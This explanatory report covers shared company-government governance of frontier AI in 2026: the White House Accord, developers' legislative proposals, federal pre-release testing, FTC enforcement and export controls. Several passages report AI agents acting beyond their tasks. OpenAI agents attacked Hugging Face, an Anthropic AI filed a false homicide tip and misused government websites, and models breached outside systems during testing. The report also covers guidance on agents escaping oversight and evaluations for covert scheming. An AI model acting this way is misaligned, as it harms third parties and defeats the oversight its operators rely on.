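# Shared Governance of Frontier AI by Companies and Governments, and the Comparison with Treaties

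## What is hybrid governance of frontier AI, and why has it been proposed?

In hybrid governance of frontier AI, companies and governments share the power to set, check or enforce the rules. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Proposals for hybrid governance multiplied in the United States during 2026, when models had begun to find serious security flaws and do parts of AI research, and Congress had still passed no law on frontier safety.

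Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios in May 2026 that AI companies and the government depend on each other so much that managing them might require a new public-private hybrid (a term from Axios's paraphrase). The companies need light regulation and contracts, and the government needs AI systems. In the published interview, Lehane named no institution and did not say how powers would be divided. His other main point was that bad politics could crush the AI companies unless they find ways to share the wealth they create, much as Alaska shares oil and gas revenue with its residents.

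Lehane does not compare the hybrid with treaties in the interview, though he has come closer to doing so elsewhere. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "something like the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections under treaty obligations. Hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, Lehane described a looser arrangement in which national AI safety institutes gradually converge on shared standards, as aviation regulators did. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that he has also invoked an IAEA-like model for international coordination that might include China. Those remarks concern relations among states, and a treaty comparison that suits an international agency does not necessarily suit the hybrid he described in May, which involves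 one government and its own companies.

### From self-regulation to public ownership

Self-regulation is at one end of the range of ways to govern frontier AI. Companies set and enforce their own rules, and no public body can compel them to act. In spring 2026, Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and decided on its own not to release it widely. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary in Just Security, pointed out that no regulator could have required that decision or blocked a wide release.

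Co-regulation comes next, with private parties writing or checking the rules under a statute that a public authority can enforce. Ordinary regulation follows, in which a legislature or agency writes the rules and companies must comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mild examples, since they require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do but do not let a regulator halt a release. Public ownership is at the far end, where the state owns the developer and makes the decisions itself.

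Hybrid governance occupies the middle of the line and takes four forms. In a signed accord, a government and companies sign the same commitments without a statute behind them, as President Trump and six companies did in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 (the Accord). A signed code backed by law gives companies a recognised way to meet duties that a statute already imposes on them, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. A licensed private regulator is authorised by a government to set standards for AI developers or to certify that developers meet them. In a jointly run or owned body, public and private interests run one institution together, or the state holds shares in a company, as it would with the 5% government stake in OpenAI that Altman has floated.

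The accord is the borderline case of hybrid governance. If the government that signs it can do nothing when a company breaks it, the arrangement is self-regulation that the government has publicly endorsed.

The line is only a rough guide, because a government could hold a veto over releases while owning nothing, or own shares and control very little. The Cairo Review, for example, describes stages through which a state might increase its control over AI developers. The first is visibility, through mandatory reporting and model evaluations. Next comes conditional permission, where the government has a say over risky releases, and then operational integration, with classified development work and government priority on hardware. Nationalisation would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis hit.

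Arrangements also shift between voluntary and mandatory without any change in the law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, give an example from the weeks after the Accord. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. Although the president had just endorsed a voluntary system, the White House then declared that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional".

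### Treaties, signatories and legal duties

Supporters of these schemes borrow words from diplomacy, sometimes changing their meaning. A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations, governed by international law, and its parties are the states or organisations it legally binds. Size does not make a company a party in this sense, although VandeHei and Allen call the AI companies "the size of industrialized nations" and other writers liken technology companies to sovereign powers.

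"Signatory" causes the most confusion because it can correctly describe both a state on its way to a binding obligation and a company that is not. In treaty law, a state that has signed is often not yet a party, because for many treaties it consents to be bound only when it later ratifies. Until then, it has only a narrow duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In a company pledge, a signatory is anyone whose name is on the document. No ratification follows, and whether the signature creates legal duties depends on the document and the law around it.

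Soft law usually means written commitments that are meant to guide conduct but that no court will enforce as such. Both soft law and treaties can be strict or weak in content. Nicolas Miailhe, in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, recalls the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a treaty that set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but supplied common definitions and a forum for comparing data. The Montreal Protocol added the limits two years later.

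Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. A company that must report an incident to an office with no powers is hardly accountable to that office. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages when a model caused catastrophic harm. This liability rule would have applied however openly the company had explained its decisions beforehand.

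### Knowledge inside the companies

The case for sharing power rests on four arguments, and a reader can accept one of them and reject the others.

One argument for hybrid governance is that good rules for a dangerous technology require detailed knowledge of it. For a frontier model, it is mostly the developer's employees who know how it came to behave as it does, what it can do (before it is released), and where its safeguards fail. Outsiders cannot learn enough from what the developer chooses to publish, so developers must help write or check the rules.

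The premises do not fully support the conclusion. A company's superior knowledge is a reason for a government to consult it or compel it to disclose information, and the government can do both without giving up any authority. It can also hire experts. The United States has already compelled disclosure. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, though the Trump administration rescinded the order. Companies also lack some of the relevant knowledge, since the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate.

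OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, states that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms", and that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. The plan centres on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it recruit quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computing. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

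Developers would also have duties of their own under the plan:

- to publish a safety framework and reports on how they follow it
- to hire an independent auditor every year
- to report critical safety incidents
- to protect whistleblowers
- to secure the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters that encode what a model has learned).

Companies that failed to comply would face enforceable consequences. OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors". A safe harbour gives legal protection, usually from lawsuits, to a company that meets a stated standard. Federal law would then override state laws on the same frontier risks.

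OpenAI accepts that a state can build its own expertise, but its proposal is still a hybrid: the government would evaluate models, and developers would decide whether to release them. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not approve or block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The public would therefore bear the risk if CAISI were underfunded.

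A reviewer for the Institute for Security and Technology argued in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the main requirements of OpenAI's blueprint, such as risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on groundwork that the company does not spell out. OpenAI admits one such gap: it wants companies evaluated for progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, but policymakers lack reliable ways to measure that progress. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, recalls that OpenAI vigorously opposed SB 1047 and helped to secure the veto. That record is a reason to judge OpenAI by which bills it supports when they come to a vote, though it does not make the blueprint a bad plan.

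Other companies would divide the power differently, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a release posing a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, developers would certify it to that body themselves. Microsoft argued in 2023 for a regulator that licenses models. Meta rejects review before release and would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. All five have the relevant technical knowledge but disagree about who should make the final decision on a release, so that knowledge evidently does not settle who should decide.

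Part of the argument still holds, because people who work inside a lab notice things that a government might not think to ask about when it compels disclosure. But a government could also place its own employees inside the lab.

### The pace of models and the pace of statutes

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and AI to the hobbits trying to hurry him. The argument is that models change within months while statutes take years, so a law detailed enough to be useful will describe systems that are already out of date. Standards should therefore come from bodies that can revise them quickly, and those bodies need the companies' engineers.

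Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) propose a version of hybrid governance in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*. They interviewed 49 industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff and analysed 150 AI bills from the 118th Congress. The interviewees agreed that existing governance was inadequate, but on little else. Under the proposal, the government would define a policy goal, and public-private "co-regulatory entities" would then write evaluation standards and keep revising them. Private auditors would certify AI systems against those standards, and legislatures and courts would settle who is liable for harm. Leadership of the co-regulatory entities would rotate to guard against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

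Legislatures can already deal with the speed of AI development by fixing the purpose and penalties in a statute and delegating the technical detail to a public agency that updates it. Speed is therefore a reason for Congress not to write test procedures into law, but it doesn't settle who should write them. Some legal thresholds also go out of date slowly because they are defined by harm rather than technology. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage.

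Some parts of the state can act quickly. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of an Anthropic model, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review is concerned that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision together, and that it remained unclear who had the authority to make it.

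The argument is stronger as a case for acting in the meantime. Delegation needs a statute, and Congress had not passed one. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements on 9 September 2026, after some of its own agents had gone rogue. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He acknowledged that frontier labs largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, and said that democratically accountable standards should replace this "fragmented system of private governance".

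In the same text he promised to start building industry standards "with or without government support". *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes similar reasoning from Amodei, who says that laws take time, so companies should set standards in parallel. Lehane says the industry's standards would complement federal law, not replace it. He gives no date or event at which public standards would supersede them, so they could well outlast the emergency that justifies them.

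### Mutual dependence

Lehane argues that a standing arrangement between the state and the companies is better than repeated conflict, because each side can seriously damage the other and neither can dictate terms. On this view, the state needs frontier models for cyber defence, intelligence and military planning, but does not make them. The companies need government contracts, permits for data centres and power, chips, access to foreign markets and some legal certainty.

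Early in 2026 the US military and Anthropic fell out because the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. By June, according to reports cited in The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. A government that relies on a company it is quarrelling with seems to need a settled procedure for dealing with it.

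A government's dependence on AI labs does not mean that the labs should help to govern. The commentary in Just Security argues that a government that declines to regulate the labs continues to need them and remains at their mercy. On this account, governments are dependent partly because they choose not to use powers available to them. Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers and reach developers through a few cloud providers. A government could license training runs above a set amount of computing power, make access to that computing power conditional on a risk assessment, and authorise a regulator to pause releases when a model crosses a defined threshold.

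States also depend on arms manufacturers without giving them joint control of procurement law. The Cairo Review predicts that the American labs will end up in a similar position, privately owned but subject to security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

In the Axios account, the first thing the companies need from government is light regulation. If so, a hybrid built on mutual need makes the strictness of the rules negotiable from the start. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, similarly complains that the proposed government stake in OpenAI might yield faster approvals for models, data-centre permits and federal contracts. It raises this only as a possibility and has no evidence of a deal. Still, officials who need a company's product, and whose budget gains when its shares rise, have less reason to regulate it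 strictly.

### Rivals that cannot slow down alone

The remaining argument is about competition. Making a model safe takes time, and a company that takes more time than its rivals loses customers, investors and staff to them. Each company therefore keeps up the pace, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. An agreement among the companies to slow down would solve the problem, but competition law may forbid it, so the government has to take part.

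Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this argument its best-known form. He had become convinced of the need to slow down for two reasons. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was accelerating progress, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the task they had been given. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). "Pacing", as he uses the word, does not mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps, which need not follow strictly in order:

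1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
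2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach understandings with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

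Antitrust law is a real but limited obstacle to cooperation between AI labs. Labs fear that working with competitors will attract antitrust scrutiny, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what the law permits. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves, according to an analysis in Lawfare. It examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, others pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. Labs that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk, because a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against anticompetitive agreements, requires an agreement. If the labs want an agreement, Congress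 could create a safe harbour for safety work, or the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance, as another Lawfare article proposes. Either measure would permit cooperation without giving the companies any public authority.

A more direct answer is to regulate every company, since the companies are trapped by the lack of a common constraint and a statute would provide one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. This works well among American companies but poorly against Chinese ones, which American law does not bind, and Amodei's third step exists for that reason. The premise that a company cannot hold back alone is also a little overstated. Evidently one can for at least a while, since Lehane says that OpenAI has slowed or stopped work on systems when it could not safeguard them.

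Critics have objected most strongly to the idea that evaluators inside a company amount to supervision. Amodei cites the banking industry, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among the staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator from METR can report what it sees, but someone else has to act on the report.

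Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, finds the same gap in the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Austin argues that FINRA works because a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new authority has no equivalent. By the definitions used here, the new authority is therefore self-regulation. Austin also regards the Accord as a soft antitrust waiver, since it gives federal approval to the companies' meetings on safety standards while leaving the administration free to prosecute any coordination it dislikes.

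Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for a frontier AI law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. By then, Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

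## What have AI companies and the US government agreed to?

The six companies that signed the Accord agreed to run safety controls on their own models, have outsiders check those controls and report the results to their boards. Separately, some developers let the federal government test their models before release. Both arrangements are voluntary. Where the government can force a company to act, its power comes from separate laws, such as export controls.

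### The text of the Accord

President Trump signed the Accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the signatories for the six companies were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (some reports name his company as SpaceX), Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign, and neither did anyone from Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the document as a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

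The Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", centers on four "layers of controls and audits". *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), a supportive article on the conservative site Townhall, reproduces all four.

The first layer is internal controls, under which each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (the degree to which a model does what its developer intends) in training and after release. The clause mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. It sets no level of capability at which a company must delay or stop anything. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, points out that the text defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal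 controls" and proposes no way to measure them.

An internal team then confirms that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. The clause says the company should "empower" this team, but it does not mention authority to halt a training run and sets no deadline for fixing problems.

The company should also work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator". An auditor usually compares what a company does with a written standard, while an evaluator tests a model to find out how it behaves. The Accord gives both the same task of assessing whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so it could pass with undemanding controls that work as designed. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test.

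Each company also chooses its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage, because the government does not have to license auditors and the arrangement can adapt as models change. But an auditor that hopes for more work from a company has a reason to be lenient. By contrast, new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

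The last layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and ensures that the company deals with what they find. This makes named directors responsible, and they will find it harder to claim later that nobody told them of a problem. Their power depends on who controls the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who obstruct him.

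Beyond the four layers, the companies agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. Musk described this as "generally grading each other's homework", but the reported text contains nothing about one company inspecting another's models. The meetings also carry an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the Accord cannot grant immunity from those suits.

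The closing lines say that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI and Anthropic had requested legislation in stronger terms earlier the same month. A bill called the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress, and according to Crowell & Moring it contains many of the same elements, including internal risk management and outside evaluation.

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It directed officials to draft a statutory definition of the new term within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. The draft definition would not change any company's duties unless Congress enacted it, in which case the wording could affect which systems existing AI laws cover.

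The Accord contains no promise to slow down, although several people who signed it had endorsed pacing two weeks earlier. The four layers also do not require a company to shut down a dangerous model or publish an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more by signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which companies commit to early warnings and to shutting systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US government, Google and Meta did not sign that declaration.

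### What the wording commits anyone to do

The Accord's verbs are weaker than the "mandates" and "requires" that news reports often use to describe these steps. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks, examined the wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The four layers follow the words "we believe each company should implement". A company cannot break a belief about what companies should do, and the former official writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement. The firmest verb, "will", appears only at the end, where the companies say that they will meet regularly, which they have their own reasons to do.

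In a passage stronger than the opening, the companies say they consider the controls critical whether or not the law requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that signed but never hired an auditor would have trouble explaining how it had kept that commitment. But the original text gives no dates, so it would be hard to say when the company had broken it.

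By law, an agreement that CFIUS negotiates to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. The former official proposes the same test for the Accord.

The Accord has some merit because companies that monitor models during training, when several of the year's incidents occurred, may catch problems earlier. But the former official objects that the Accord does not change the commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities, and a company can satisfy every clause without changing its release schedule.

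Verification is harder. Although an outsider can find out whether a company has an auditor or a board committee, whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion until someone defines the word. The Cato Institute calls the companies' commitments "explicit and clear," but there is good reason to doubt this, since it also asks which agency or document would decide whether controls are robust.

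The outside auditor provides some monitoring, but the results go to the company's own board. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the page lists no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

CFIUS can insist on strict terms because it can recommend that the president block a deal if the investor refuses them, and breaking an agreement can bring a heavy fine. AI companies do not need any approval that depends on signing or obeying the Accord. The Accord also does not look like a contract, since the government promises nothing in return. It most resembles the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, though the former official finds it less detailed.

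Townhall instead describes enforcement by the market. A company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price. Those pressures are real, but customers and investors can respond only to what they learn, and a company may keep its audit results private.

Administration officials met representatives of the six companies on 3 December 2026 and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these milestones from a White House statement:

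- By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, it would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make the commitments clearly easier to verify, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But there is still no penalty for missing them, and the standards remain internal. Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the one for minimum standards, so an auditor could start work before the standards it would audit against are settled.

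The best evidence that the Accord has affected companies' behaviour comes from OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI, citing its commitments under the Accord, signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

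This is more access than the Accord provides for. It is uncertain how far the Accord caused it, since Altman had promised embedded evaluators in mid-September, before any signing at the White House. OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, for which California has since sued the company.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The Accord names no agency to supervise it, but breaking a public promise can still be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The Cato Institute argues that the government could use this ban to enforce the Accord, because the FTC could act against a company that publicly promised outside audits and didn't have them.

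Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. "We believe each company should" is a poor basis for a deception case because it makes no factual claim about any company. A company's own later statements are more useful. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it wrote that under the Accord "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". If OpenAI ended the assessments but kept advertising them, the FTC would have a plausible case. The agency would still have to show that the claim was material, which would be easier for a bank choosing a model to run in its systems than for someone planning a holiday with a chatbot.

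The usual remedy is weak. ABC News notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Most cases end in a settlement in which the company promises not to deceive people again and accepts years of compliance reporting. The FTC can seek fines if the company then breaks the settlement. In 2021, the Supreme Court further limited the agency by ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that it could not recover customers' money through its main route to court.

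Enforcement can take years, as it did with Facebook. The company settled FTC charges that it had broken privacy promises, and it paid no fine. The settlement order became final in 2012. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order, a large penalty even for a company its size. A frontier developer could release many generations of models in those seven years.

Even without a broken promise, the FTC could argue that a company's conduct was unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, stressed that requirement in 2024 when he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan contrasts that dissent with the agency's recent position that a company is responsible for what its AI agents do.

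By the end of September 2026, the FTC had opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. That power may be more useful than any remedy the FTC imposes, because officials could use it to check whether a company's controls match its public description of them.

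### Government testing before release

The government's testing programme is older than the Accord and works differently. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These gave government staff access to major new models before and after release, so that they could test the models and suggest improvements. The staff could advise a company to delay a release but had no power to require it.

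On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order that broadened such access. It provides for government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Crowell & Moring describe the scheme as voluntary and link it to the cybersecurity risks of new models. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could offer less time and still take part. The order also doesn't guarantee that release will wait until the testers finish.

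The White House then prepared a framework for the reviews. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the framework was complete and would test the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. That is narrower than the Accord, which also mentions biological and chemical threats. The same day, officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, also helped review the framework.

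The White House did not publish the framework, which was still unavailable in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller developers that the secrecy might favour larger rivals. Without a published standard, the public also cannot judge the government's review of a particular model, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September.

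CAISI is poorly placed to fill the gap. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been running both. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

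Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to detect interference without published reports. The centre has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match the president's preferred term.

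### Where the government can still compel

In mid-2026, the US government temporarily took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market with an export-control order. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain products or technology to foreigners. When an online model has users in many countries, barring the company from serving foreigners can in effect stop it from operating the model at all. The Cato Institute calls such controls a "de facto" market ban.

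Unlike the Accord, an order like this is legally enforceable. Breaking it can lead to large fines and, for wilful violations, prison. It also has few of the usual safeguards of regulation, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the general law on administrative procedure, including its provisions for judicial review. A company can negotiate with officials or bring a constitutional claim, but it has little chance of arguing before a judge that the government misread the evidence.

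Export controls also fit the problem badly, because they regulate who receives a technology, and a model that can break into computers is dangerous in American hands too. Cato complains that the Accord does nothing to limit such interventions. It lists what companies should do but sets no duties for the government. It also doesn't say whether a good audit would protect a company from an order, so a signatory could follow all four layers and still have its model taken offline.

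On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group meant to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Department of War and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Baker Botts, it is also to consider how existing liability laws could be used to hold AI companies to account.

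This Force made the October statement that reporting security incidents was "not optional", but the Accord contains no duty to report incidents to the government. Federal guidance issued on 16 October by CAISI and two security agencies did not create one either. It sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their instructions. The practices include a reporting stage, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes all ten as voluntary.

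A reporting duty would need a definition of what to report, and the guidance supplies one. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the guidance counts its actions as instructed, so they do not by themselves make a control incident. A rule using this definition would therefore cover an agent that breaks into another company unprompted, but if a criminal had hijacked the agent, the break-in could go unreported unless ordinary cybersecurity law covered it.

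A presidential task force cannot create a general legal duty by announcing one. Some state laws do impose duties, such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. At the federal level, the effect of the Force's statement depends mostly on its members' other powers. Companies have reason to take the request seriously because the group includes the head of the FTC and the government has already taken one model offline. This puts real pressure on companies, but they cannot easily tell in advance what will provoke it.

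### One model from training to release

Suppose one of the six signatories trains a new model in 2027 and finds that it is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The company has met the December milestones and takes part in government testing.

| Stage | Who sees the model | Who may object | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company's researchers and internal oversight team; outside assessors, if their contracts cover training | The same people | Management or the board |
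| Internal testing and use | The same people, and other employees who use the model | The same people | Management or the board |
| Government review, up to 30 days before release | CAISI and any other agency involved in the review | Government testers, in addition to the company's own staff and assessors | Management or the board; the government only by using another law |
| Release decision | Executives; the board committee sees reports from the internal team and auditor | The committee, the auditor and government officials | Management or the board; the government through export controls, where they apply |
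| After release | Customers, independent researchers and attackers | Anyone; the FTC and state attorneys general can investigate or sue | The company; the government through export controls; a court, if it grants an injunction |

The government's 30-day period is counted back from release, so a model can do damage before the period begins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models breached other organisations' systems during safety testing. In the example, the new model could break into a hospital's network while the company was still measuring its abilities, before any federal tester had seen it. The October guidance leaves the decision to start or resume a training run with company leaders, and recommends that they go ahead only when they are satisfied with a risk assessment.

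An outside assessor who finds a serious problem during training can tell the oversight team and the board committee. The contract determines whether the assessor can also tell the public or the government. OpenAI says that Goodfire will publish what it discovers, although OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for that work. The Accord does not require the other five companies to let their assessors publish their findings.

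Companies sometimes choose to hold back a model. In the week the Accord was signed, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. OpenAI made that decision under its own procedures, which also allow it to reverse the decision.

If the developer in the example had not signed the Accord, it would need no oversight team, auditor or board committee unless state law required them. It could also decline the government's review. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the Accord's practices as the standard of reasonable care for the whole industry, so that a company ignoring them would be more likely to lose a negligence case. The Accord would then have some legal effect on companies that never signed it, but only after someone had been harmed and had sued.

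## How does a signed code work when the law stands behind it?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main working example of co-regulation for frontier AI. Companies sign it voluntarily, but the law behind it, the AI Act of 2024, binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU whether or not they sign.

Article 53 of the Act, in the version the European Commission publishes, requires these companies to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build products on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Some openly released models are exempt from the first two duties.

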